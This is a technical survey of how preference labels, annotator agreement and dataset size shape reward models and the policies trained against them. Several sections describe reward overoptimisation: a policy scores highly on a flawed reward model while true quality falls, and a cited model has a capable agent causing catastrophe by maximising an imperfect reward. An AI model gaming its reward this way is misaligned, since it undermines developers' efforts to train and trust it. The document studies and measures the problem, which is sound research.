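Labeling *OSReward* (2026), a test for reward models that judge computer-using agents, took about 800 hours. Six computer science graduate students replayed each agent's actions step by step and wrote the reasons for their verdicts. Three of them judged each case independently, and experienced researchers settled the disagreements.

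Averaging several judgements can make a test set reliable even when single judgements are very unreliable, but not always. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), experts rated transcripts of simulated counselling sessions. On four of the five scales, reliability was between 0.20 and 0.26 for a single expert and an estimated 0.79 to 0.84 for an average over eight to ten experts. On the fifth scale, it rose only from 0.03 to 0.30. That scale concerns how counsellors handle a client's resistance, and the simulated clients hardly resisted.

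### Clear preferences and near-ties

Repeated labels also reveal how close a pair is. A cheaper way to find out is to ask the annotator, as Meta did for Llama 2. The accuracy of its two reward models, each on its own kind of test data, depended heavily on the answer:

| How much better the chosen answer was | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
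| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Meta's annotators also agreed with each other more on the clearer pairs, so near-ties are hard for both people and reward models. The clearer pairs matter most for keeping the policy from giving bad answers.

Developers can give stronger preferences more weight in training. In HelpSteer2-Preference, counting a "much better" pair three times as heavily as a "slightly better" one raised the RewardBench score from 91.5% to 92.7%. Requiring a larger score gap for stronger preferences, a method Meta had used, left it at 91.5%.

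But the strengths in that dataset were averages over about three annotators, so they reflected agreement as well as each person's own rating. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) separated the two on MultiPref, which has four labels per pair from workers of different expertise. Its method trains the reward model to put a larger score gap between two answers when the preference is stronger. Using agreement among the four annotators to measure strength raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over ordinary training. Using the annotators' own "slight" or "clear" ratings raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response times, which often indicate hesitation, did not help here, perhaps because annotators also had to write justifications.

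The experiment is convincing because Kaufmann and colleagues repeated every setting 30 times and included a control with random strengths. The control beat the main baseline on MultiPref's own test pairs, so part of the effect on those pairs came from the training method. On RewardBench 2, only informative strengths helped.

The reward model trained using annotator agreement matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs, so each pair was worth about 1.4 ordinary ones. This makes the method worthwhile for anyone who already has four labels per pair, but buying the extra labels for this purpose is harder to justify. Even if majority voting multiplied the gain by the factor of 1.5 from the summarisation study, four labels on one pair would be worth only about two on separate pairs.

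### How well experts agree

Experts should make fewer mistakes than crowdworkers, at least on questions that require knowledge. Whether they also agree more depends on the question. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented mental health messages. Despite a shared rubric, the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from the responses and not from the raters, was between 0.09 and 0.30 on the eight rating factors. A common minimum is 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad response does the most damage.

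In interviews, each of the three psychiatrists described a coherent approach. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave weight to cultural background. Adding more psychiatrists would not remove these differences, and averaging their judgments would only produce a compromise that depends on which schools of thought the panel happened to include.

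Preference labels would avoid the part of this problem that comes from strictness, but not the part that comes from differences in approach. Some of the psychiatrists were consistently stricter than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, but marking every response down by the same amount doesn't change which of two responses a rater prefers.

Other studies of similar material found much better agreement. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians who rated how chatbots handled suicide risk reached a reliability of about 0.77. Their scales covered specific behaviours, such as guiding the user to human care, which may leave less room for competing philosophies. In *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025), two experts chose the same counselling reply in 87% of 200 pairs. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging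 Empathic Communication* (2025), the same experts agreed moderately about empathy, at 0.53, but much less about fluency, at 0.28. Professional qualifications alone therefore don't reliably predict how consistent the labels will be.

### Whether expert labels make better reward models

The cleanest test would be to have experts and crowdworkers label the same pairs, train one reward model on each group's labels, and score both models against a ground truth that comes from neither group. MultiPref's mix of annotators would allow a similar test, but Kaufmann and colleagues pooled all four labels for each pair.

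The nearest thing to such a test comes from NVIDIA. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, used a general pool of annotators for ordinary prompts, people with relevant degrees for science and mathematics, and people with work experience in software engineering for code. After the usual filtering, kappa was practically the same for all three groups, at 0.896, 0.894 and 0.897. The team also trained a 70-billion-parameter reward model on each part alone:

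| Training data | Pairs | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, code only | JudgeBench | JudgeBench, code only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 77.1 | 63.1 | 69.7 | 59.5 |
| Science and mathematics specialists | 4,918 | 78.4 | 68.5 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
| Code specialists | 8,857 | 73.5 | 65.5 | 72.0 | 54.8 |

The science and mathematics data performed about as well as the general data with roughly a quarter of the pairs. The specialists' labels could explain this, but the prompts also differed, and a reward model improves more from early comparisons than from later ones.

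The engineers' labels gave worse results on code than the scientists' did. Wang and colleagues attribute this to having asked the engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, when both tests measure only correctness. Consistent with this, the reward model scored 94.0% on RM-Bench pairs where the better answer also had the more elaborate presentation, and 52.2% where the worse answer did. The instructions probably mattered more here than the annotators' expertise.

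A medical experiment was better controlled but did not use preferences. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports on two 8-billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning to calculate clinical scores. They differed only in their reward labels: one used a benchmark's original labels, and the other used labels recomputed under physicians' supervision. On 50 cases that physicians had labelled, the model trained with the recomputed labels was right 51.9% of the time, compared with 38.4% for the other. The size of the gap is uncertain with so few cases. The result supports correcting wrong answers with expert help, but it doesn't show how physicians would compare with cheaper annotators on a matter of judgement.

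### What an expert label is worth

Until someone runs the direct test, the rule for random errors gives a rough guide to price. If experts are right with probability p_expert and crowdworkers with probability p_crowd, an expert label is worth

(2p_expert − 1)² / (2p_crowd − 1)²

crowd labels. Experts are the better purchase if they cost less than this multiple of the crowd's price.

| Crowdworkers are right | Experts right 75% of the time | Experts right 85% | Experts right 95% |
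|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 6.3 | 12.3 | 20.3 |
| 70% | 1.6 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| 80% | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

*Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set with difficult questions from 30 subjects, offered experts $250 an hour. Suppose such experts are right 85% of the time and work as fast as crowdworkers. If the crowd is right 70% of the time, experts are worth hiring only where crowdworkers cost more than $82 an hour. If the crowd is right only 60% of the time, that threshold is about $20. Whether to hire experts therefore depends mostly on how close the crowd's accuracy is to chance, which a developer can estimate by having experts label a few hundred of the pairs the crowd labeled.

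The formula fails when most crowdworkers make the same mistake. It gives labels the same value whether 40% or 60% of crowdworkers choose the right answer, because it squares the difference from 50%. But at 40%, more labels would only reinforce the wrong ranking, so experts are worth any affordable price. The formula also leaves out the cost of producing pairs, and including it would favour better labels. Finally, the comparison is valid only if both groups are trying to answer the same question, and psychiatrists and chatbot users may want different things from a reply.

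Average accuracy can also hide which questions benefit most from expert labels. Suppose crowdworkers are right on 80% of everyday questions but 55% of technical ones, and experts are right on 95% of both. An expert label is then worth 2.3 crowd labels on everyday questions and 81 on technical ones, so sending experts only the technical pairs would make the best use of their time.

### Disagreement as information

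These calculations all assume that one answer is better and that whoever chose the other made a mistake. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) rejects this assumption and argues that models should learn how people's judgements are distributed, not just which one is most common. For a preference pair, this means training on a soft label, the share of annotators who chose each answer. If 70% chose A, and Δ is the score of A minus the score of B, the loss is

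loss = −0.7 log σ(Δ) − 0.3 log σ(−Δ)

which is smallest at a gap of 0.85. A majority label for A would instead keep pushing the gap up. Using every annotator's label as a separate comparison has the same effect as a soft label, so developers who already collect several votes need only stop throwing the minority away.

Collecting the votes is the expensive part, and a few votes give only a crude estimate of how opinion divides. If people split 70 to 30 on a pair, three annotators will still be unanimous 37% of the time.

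Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, compared soft labels with majority labels on the same pairs, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama. They tested on RewardBench and on PPE-P, a collection of human preferences:

| Training data | Labels | RewardBench accuracy | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Soft | 71.7% | 59.3% | 0.236 |
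| MultiPref | Majority | 75.9% | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3 | Soft | 79.4% | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3 | Majority | 77.7% | 60.3% | 0.285 |

Soft labels did not reliably improve accuracy, but they did make the predicted probabilities on human preferences more realistic, as measured by the Brier score. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and a model that always predicts 50% gets 0.25. The majority-label models were so overconfident that they scored worse than that.

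The overconfidence hurt the policy in reinforcement learning. When a larger reward model judged the outputs, reward models trained on soft and majority labels did about equally well in best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of their scores. But PPO also uses the size of the scores, and the policy trained with majority labels soon got worse.

It is less clear that the annotators' actual disagreements produced these gains, because label smoothing also prevents overconfidence and needs no extra labels. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026), a paper on natural language inference, criticises earlier soft-label studies for not comparing against label smoothing. Fang and colleagues' baselines don't include it either.

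Soft labels also have a limit that more votes can't remove. A small score gap can mean that two answers are equally good to everyone, or that people feel strongly in both directions. To separate these cases, some reward models predict both an average score r and a spread s for each answer:

P(A over B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like σ. On its own, this version did no better than ordinary training. Doubling every score and every spread leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine how large the spreads are.

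Fang and colleagues fixed the scale with two extra labels per answer, which record whether it meets a low and a high standard of quality. RewardBench accuracy on the MultiPref data rose from 71.7% to between 78% and 82%. But the extra labels came from a strong existing reward model or from language models, and the ordinary reward models were trained without them. Some of the gain probably comes from the labelling models' knowledge rather than from better treatment of disagreement. On PPE-P, two of the three versions trained on MultiPref did worse than the model trained with plain soft labels.

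*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead trains reward models to predict a probability for each step on a rating scale. The prediction can have two peaks when some people love an answer and others hate it. Its reward models were 2.9% to 7.4% more accurate than earlier ones, but many of those had different base models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of representing disagreement.

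Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, trained a small group of reward models instead of one, so that the share of models preferring each answer matches the share of annotators who prefer it. If 70% of people prefer answer A and 30% prefer B, a single reward model that prefers A has a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09. Ten models have no error if seven prefer A and three prefer B. Halpern and colleagues proved that the number of models needed grows only in inverse proportion to the error one accepts, and their trained groups had a lower error than the best possible single reward model. Each reward model yields its own policy, so the developer has to decide whether users see several answers, choose a policy that suits them, or get one at random.

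## How far a policy can be improved with a given number of comparisons

More comparisons improve the policy, but slowly. Researchers have measured this in simulations with a gold reward model, where they can check the true quality of every answer. Under a law proposed in 2026, 500 times as many comparisons raise the largest achievable improvement by only about 40%. The number of comparisons also limits how hard developers can optimise the policy before it starts to get worse.

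### Quality rises, peaks and falls

Gao and colleagues trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 comparisons from their gold model, which has 6 billion. They then used these reward models to improve a policy with 1.2 billion parameters. One of their test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With best-of-n sampling, a 12-million-parameter reward model chose these answers:

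| Attempts (n) | Chosen answer | Reward model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The reward model's score for the chosen answer can only rise as n, the number of answers sampled, grows, because there are more answers to pick from. The gold model's score went up, down and up again. Ten samples were enough to find the right answer, a sponge, but the reward model scored a tornado much higher when that answer appeared. The gold model also scored a pothole above the sponge, so the "true quality" it measures in these simulations does not always match human judgment.

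Averages over many questions are much smoother. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the average gain in gold score:

best-of-n sampling: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

Here α determines how fast quality rises at first, and β determines how strongly overoptimization reduces it. Both depend on the reward model and the method.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). With α at 0.8 and β at 0.2, for example, the policy gains at most 0.8 standard deviations of the gold score. It does so at a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. At a KL divergence of 16, the gain has fallen to zero. A reward model with half the β could double the peak gain to 1.6, but reaching it would take about 24 million answers per prompt.

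Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They are less sure of the reinforcement learning formula near the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

If true quality falls instead of levelling off, the reward model is making worse errors on the answers it scores highest. For instance, it may have learned from ordinary answers that longer is better, and then give its top scores to answers that are far too long. Independent noise alone need not cause a decline. If the score were true quality plus independent Gaussian noise of the same variance, half of any increase in the score would be real, and true quality would keep rising.

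### More comparisons raise the peak

Gao and colleagues trained 12-million-parameter reward models on datasets of different sizes. Larger datasets led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization with both best-of-n sampling and PPO.

Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size learned almost nothing. Above that threshold they all improved, the larger ones generally faster. Surprisingly, large reward models needed as many comparisons as small ones to start improving. Gao and colleagues note that some of their unpublished results contradict this, so the threshold may be specific to their setup.

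One explanation for the threshold would be that reward models need a minimum number of training steps, which a small dataset does not provide. The researchers tested this by training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times:

| Training data | Training examples processed | Loss on held-out comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | 0 | 0.693 |
| 2,000 comparisons, once | 2,000 | 0.686 |
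| 2,000 comparisons, four times | 8,000 | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons, once | 8,000 | 0.655 |

Repeating the data improved on guessing only about a quarter as much as using 8,000 different comparisons did. It did not change the policy's gold score, while four times as much data raised it substantially. Developers therefore cannot make up for a shortage of labels by training longer, at least at this scale.

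Gao and colleagues found that the coefficients α and β changed smoothly with the number of parameters in the reward model, but less regularly with the number of comparisons, for which they found no clean scaling law. They also found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimization, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data.

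The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better and gained less than the smaller one, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This suggests that the reward model rather than the policy determines when overoptimization begins, although two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used openly available models to reproduce the original study's finding that more data led to better gold scores. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and their reward models had 44 million and were trained on up to 46,000 comparisons. With best-of-n sampling, they had difficulty seeing any overoptimization until they made 25% of the labels wrong, even though they tried up to 12,500 answers per prompt.

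### The best of 2M answers

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed the missing law in September 2026. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence that developers allow, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

so whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit.

The argument treats optimization as a problem of choosing from a large collection of possible answers. The true quality of each answer is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy that knows nothing about quality gets an average answer. The labels let it choose a better one, but only up to a point:

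1. Each comparison involves two answers, so M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers.
2. The labels contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average.
3. At best, then, the labels identify the highest-quality answer among 2M.
4. The highest of N Gaussian draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

*Gaussian Extreme Values* (Nobel, 2023) gives the last step, a standard result, as follows. The chance that a single draw lies more than t standard deviations above the mean falls roughly as e^(−t²/2). The highest of N draws is therefore likely to be near t = √(2 log N), where N × e^(−t²/2) = 1.

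The expected quality of the best draw grows very slowly with the number of draws. By the formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, the best of 10 draws is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 is 3.2, and the best of 100,000 is 4.4. Very good answers are so rare that finding a slightly better one takes many more draws.

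The KL budget limits the gain in a similar way. Choosing the best of n answers gives a KL divergence of about log n − 1 from the starting policy, and the best answer scores at most σ√(2 log n) above average. More generally, a policy with a KL divergence of K can gain at most σ√(2K), whichever algorithm trained it. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that this limit holds whenever extreme scores under the starting policy are no more common than in a Gaussian distribution.

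Putting the two limits together gives

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of the collection that would be a suitable answer to a given prompt. If only 1% of the compared answers are relevant to a prompt, the policy can choose from only about 0.02M of them.

A policy can come close to this limit if the comparisons are chosen suitably. The proof uses M comparisons to compare every pair among about √(2M) answers, which ranks them completely. With 300,000 comparisons, that would be about 775 answers. The logarithm of √(2M) is half the logarithm of 2M, so when many of the answers are relevant, the gain is smaller than the upper limit by a factor of at most about √2. Random labelling errors of the Bradley-Terry kind don't change the form of the law, because each answer is compared with hundreds of others and the errors average out. However, the errors may mean that the pattern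 appears only with more comparisons.

For a worked example, take an increase from 600 comparisons to 300,000. The natural logarithm of M goes from 6.4 to 12.6, and its square root from 2.53 to 3.55, an increase of 40%. The exact limit also depends on p:

| Share of answers relevant to a prompt (p) | Limit with 600 comparisons | Limit with 300,000 comparisons | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.8σ | 5.2σ | 37% |
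| 10% | 3.1σ | 4.7σ | 51% |
| 1% | 2.3σ | 4.2σ | 84% |

These figures assume that K is large enough not to matter. An additional comparison helps more when the answers to different prompts have less in common. Nobody has measured p for real prompts, so 40% is only a rough guide.

### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues tested this law in the experiment with 600 to 300,000 simulated comparisons. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A separate 4-billion-parameter policy answered prompts from Chatbot Arena.

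The researchers measured the gains on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each. They tried best-of-n sampling and also reweighted all the answers by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. This reweighting approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

In some runs, the researchers drew the labels at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities instead of always favouring the better answer. As a result, 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. They then compared how well different curves fitted the highest gain at each dataset size, as measured by R²:

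| Reward model | Labels | Method | Fit of √log M | Fit of log M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Noiseless | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 |
| 4 billion | Noiseless | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 |

The two curves fit almost equally well for the smallest reward model, and the plain logarithm fits slightly better when the labels are noisy. With noiseless labels, the square root fits better for the two larger reward models, and the differences are statistically significant.

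The two curves are hard to tell apart because they are almost the same between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. At about 13,400 comparisons, halfway along that range on a logarithmic axis, the plain logarithm predicts 50% of the total increase in gain and the square-root form predicts 54%. They differ more for much larger datasets. With 30 million comparisons, 100 times the top of the range, the plain logarithm predicts a further gain equal to 74% of that increase, and the square-root form predicts 58%.

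Two features of the experiment may have affected the shape of the curve. Each training step used 600 comparisons, so the reward model trained for one step on the smallest dataset and 500 on the largest. Part of the early improvement may therefore come from longer training, although repeating the data made little difference in Gao and colleagues' test. The search for the best n also stopped at 8,192. If quality on the largest datasets would have peaked at a higher n, the measured gains there are too low, which would make the curve bend more and favour the square-root form.

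The 40% in the worked example was also not measured. The researchers fitted curves of the form a + b√log M, and the gain itself rises by 40% only if the constant a is zero.

### Where the theory departs from practice

The derivation assumes Gaussian rewards, but the gold scores were not quite Gaussian. When Aouad and colleagues plotted the scores of 8,192 answers to each of four prompts, all four distributions had a longer tail of low scores. The creative writing prompt had the strongest skew, at −0.75 (a Gaussian has zero). The law still fitted well, so it seems to hold even when rewards are moderately non-Gaussian.

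Larger departures from a Gaussian distribution would matter more. On a factual question with one correct answer, many attempts may be equally good. Once the policy reliably answers such a question correctly, neither more comparisons nor a larger KL budget can improve its answers. If outstanding answers are more common than in a Gaussian distribution, the gain could grow faster than the law predicts.

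A more basic problem is that the theory assumes the reward model cannot generalise from one answer to another. All the test prompts in the experiment were new, so their answers had almost certainly not appeared in any comparison. Taken literally, the theory predicts no gain on such answers, but the reward models still identified better ones because they had learned what good answers have in common.

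The overlap p represents this kind of generalisation only crudely. If quality depended on just a few features, such as correctness and length, a few thousand comparisons might be enough to learn how much each one matters. After that, only the KL budget would limit the gain. The formula is therefore a strict upper limit in the theoretical model, but not for real reward models. The experiment shows that the curve has about the right shape, but it doesn't establish that the argument explains why.

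The theory also doesn't describe the decline after the peak. Its proof uses an ideal reward model that scores each answer at its expected quality given the labels. Optimising against such a model never lowers average quality, so the predicted gain levels off when the KL budget exceeds what the data supports. Real reward models have systematic errors, so optimising past the peak makes the policy worse. Gao and colleagues' β measures how quickly that happens, but there is still no simple formula for how β depends on the number of comparisons.

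No humans labelled the comparisons in these tests of the law. The researchers only selected or reweighted answers that an existing policy had written, rather than training a policy against the reward models. A policy trained with PPO can drift further, to answers that the starting policy would practically never write.

### How hard to optimise

With more comparisons, a developer can optimise the policy further. Under the law, the KL budget should grow in step with log(pM), so each doubling of the comparisons justifies an increase of about 0.7 in the KL divergence. A smaller budget misses some of the achievable improvement, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

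For best-of-n sampling, this means increasing n in proportion to the number of comparisons. If a developer with 10,000 comparisons gets the best results at n = 200, they could try n = 800 with 40,000 comparisons. Under the plan with √(2M) fully ranked answers, n grows only with the square root of the number of comparisons, which would give n = 400. Any value from 400 to 800 would be a reasonable place to start.

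The law does not give the original value of 200, which depends on p and on the quality of the reward model. Developers have to find it by measuring true quality at several values of n, for instance with new human labels. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that average true quality has at most one peak as n grows, so if quality clearly declines between two values of n, the peak comes before the larger one. This result applies only to averages, as the examples of the sponge and the pothole show.

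KL budgets from best-of-n sampling do not apply to PPO. Choosing the best of 8,192 answers has a KL divergence of only 8, while PPO policies in simulations often exceed 100. Much of that divergence has little to do with quality, because a policy can change its wording in many ways that do not affect the score. Gao and colleagues found the two methods much more similar at equal reward-model scores, although PPO eventually reached a higher gold score. The qualitative advice still applies to PPO, but developers need to find its KL budget separately.

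In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty did not improve the policy's quality at any given KL divergence. It made training settle earlier, much as stopping it early would. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings, but if it holds generally, a penalty is useful only for choosing the stopping point.

Even a strict KL limit does not protect against some kinds of reward model error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) treats the reward model's score as true quality plus an error. If very large errors are common enough (a heavy-tailed distribution), a policy under a KL penalty can reach an arbitrarily high score with almost no improvement in true quality, by occasionally producing an answer that the reward model enormously overrates. If large errors are rare and unrelated to quality, optimising under a KL penalty does improve the policy. Developers should therefore check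 a reward model for extreme mistakes as well as for average accuracy.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about much more capable systems. In its model, an agent maximizes an imperfect reward function based only on outcomes. If the agent is sufficiently capable, it causes a catastrophe unless people supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want, and a single comparison provides at most one bit. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results, just as a policy does best when developers stop at the peak. The model's assumptions differ greatly from the conditions of today's reward models, but in both cases the safe amount of optimization depends on how much information people have provided.

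### Collecting comparisons in rounds

The law assumes that developers choose all the pairs in advance, but many collect them in rounds, as Anthropic and Meta did. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to estimate the benefit. If developers divide a total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, the gain increases by

βd log k

This assumes that α and β stay the same and that each round starts from the previous round's policy. The second round adds the most, and each later round adds less than the one before.

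*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four such rounds, with 1,000 new comparisons in each and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. As the formula suggests, each round helped less than the one before, and most methods improved little after the third. But continuing from the previous policy, as the formula assumes, worked badly, because later rounds usually failed to repair a policy that had overoptimised. Restarting from the original policy each round and keeping only the improved reward model was more reliable.

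Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far, 4,000 by the last round, worked best. It did better than keeping the dataset at 1,000 by sampling from every round, so the number of comparisons mattered here too. Under the law with p = 1, going from 1,000 to 4,000 comparisons would raise the achievable gain by only about 9%.

As in Anthropic's test, fresh comparisons helped even when the number of comparisons stayed the same. A reward model trained only on the 1,000 comparisons from the last round did clearly better than the one from the first round. The policy trained with the first-round model ended up worse than it started when PPO pushed the KL divergence beyond about 200. The earlier comparisons still contributed indirectly, since they had shaped the policy that wrote the new answers. A law based only on the number of comparisons cannot account for the benefit of fresh ones,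 and Aouad and colleagues leave pairs chosen as training proceeds to future work.

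## How reward-model errors carry over to the policy

Cleaner labels usually lead to a better policy. A higher score on a reward-model benchmark predicts a better policy much less reliably. In one experiment, a reward model that scored 19 points higher on RewardBench produced a slightly worse policy. Most of the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025 and comes from policies with at most 13 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for today's models.

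### Noisy labels and the policy

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) directly measured how corrupted preference labels affect the trained policy. Their 770-million-parameter policy either summarised Reddit posts or answered requests from Anthropic's helpfulness data. An 11-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled pairs of the policy's answers, and the researchers corrupted some of these labels before training the policy on them with DPO. They then measured the win rate, the share of test prompts on which the gold model scored the trained policy's answer above the starting policy's.

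They simulated labeling errors in three ways, each tuned to produce error rates from 5% to 50%. The first flipped labels at random. The second simulated an annotator who follows the Bradley-Terry model and so errs mostly on pairs with close scores. The third simulated an annotator who sees each answer's gold score with a random Gaussian error added and picks the answer that then scores higher.

When less than 30% of the labels were wrong, ten more percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The rule for random errors predicts this kind of acceleration. Under that rule, going from 20% to 30% wrong labels is like removing slightly more than half of the dataset, while going from 40% to just 45% is like removing three quarters of it.

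Even with 45% of labels wrong, the trained policy beat the starting policy on more than half of the prompts. By the rule, each label was then worth a hundredth of a clean one, but there were many labels. If training used all 93,000 entries in the Reddit training set, with four pairs per prompt, there were about 370,000 pairs, worth about 3,700 clean ones. At 50% noise, where the labels are random, the win rate fell below one half. Training on random labels still changes the policy, and a random change to a trained model usually makes it worse.

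The three kinds of noise did about equal harm at equal error rates. This is a little surprising, because a wrong label on a close pair should matter less than one on a clear pair. But none of the three includes mistakes that most annotators share, so the experiment didn't test the errors that extra labels cannot fix.

The researchers also tested several remedies. A stronger KL penalty did not help and sometimes made things worse, and more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) clearly hurt. Filtering worked better for the second and third kinds of noise. Keeping only pairs for which the gold model's score gap implied at least 80% confidence (a gap of about 1.4) removed more than half of the pairs but still improved the policy at every noise rate. Filtering did not help with random flips, which are as common on clear pairs as on close ones. A threshold of 99%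 removed so much data that the policy got worse in every case.

Stiennon and colleagues had found the opposite, that leaving out low-confidence labels made their reward model less accurate. The most likely reason for the difference is that they had only the annotators' own confidence to go by, while Gao, Alon and Metzler filtered with the gold model's scores, which no developer has.

### Clean and noisy reward models

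With PPO, label errors reach the policy through the reward model. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on Anthropic's data and another on the same data with 30% of the labels flipped. It then ran PPO against each and tracked true quality with a larger reward model from the Open Assistant project.

With the clean reward model, true quality kept rising. With the noisy one, it declined late in training, and the policy also moved further from its starting point. The clean policy ended with a win rate of 74.3% and the noisy one with 48.7%. Because these rates add up to more than 100%, they can't come from comparing the two policies with each other. GPT-4 apparently compared each policy's answers with the same reference answers. The noisy policy was therefore about as good as the reference answers, and its win rate doesn't show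 that training made it worse. Since its quality fell only late in training, stopping earlier would probably have narrowed the gap.

The team also split the original, unflipped data by the reward model's loss on each pair during training. A reward model trained only on the half with low, stable losses led to a better policy than one trained on all the data. In one high-loss pair, a user asks for a good place to hide evidence, and the label favours the answer with tips over the refusal. Any developer can use this method, unlike the gold-model filter, but it also drops unusual, genuine preferences, as other filters based on a reward model do.

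The same paper allows a rough check of whether accuracy carries over to the policy. It compares five ways of training a reward model, including label smoothing and the correction used in Robust DPO. In the paper's own method, two reward models train side by side, and each selects the pairs that the other learns from. The policies seem to come from reward models trained on unaltered labels:

| Reward-model training | Accuracy on Anthropic's data | RewardBench | Policy's wins and losses, helpfulness | Policy's wins and losses, harmlessness |
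|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.1% | 66.5% | 32%, 25% | 40%, 21% |
| Label smoothing | 68.6% | 69.8% | 30%, 25% | 52%, 16% |
| Robust correction | 69.2% | 74.0% | 41%, 16% | 54%, 25% |
| ROPO | 69.3% | 72.5% | 39%, 14% | 46%, 22% |
| Two reward models | 72.4% | 77.6% | 44%, 14% | 55%, 16% |

The most accurate reward model gave the best policy on both tests. On helpfulness, the two least accurate ones gave clearly worse policies than the other three. On harmlessness, the policy rankings followed reward-model accuracy less closely. Label smoothing ranked second by wins minus losses, although its reward model was the second least accurate. Five reward models are too few to conclude more than that accuracy was a useful guide here, and it matters that all five had the same base model and the same comparisons.

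### Does a better reward model give a better policy?

Meta's researchers wrote in 2023 that, all else being equal, a better reward model leads directly to a better chat model, and they relied on this when building Llama 2. They reported no experiment that varied the reward model and measured the effect on the policy, but they did check that the reward model's scores rose with human ratings. They also retrained the reward model on answers from each new version of the policy, so that it would not have to score answers very different from those it was trained on.

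Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran the missing experiment on Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters. They trained reward models of two sizes, each on UltraFeedback alone and on a larger mixture that added five more datasets. They tested each reward model on RewardBench, used it to pick the best of 16 answers, and finally ran PPO against it:

| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best-of-16 sampling | Grade-school mathematics after PPO | Average of all tests after PPO |
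|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13 billion, mixture | 79.8 | 7.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70 billion, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
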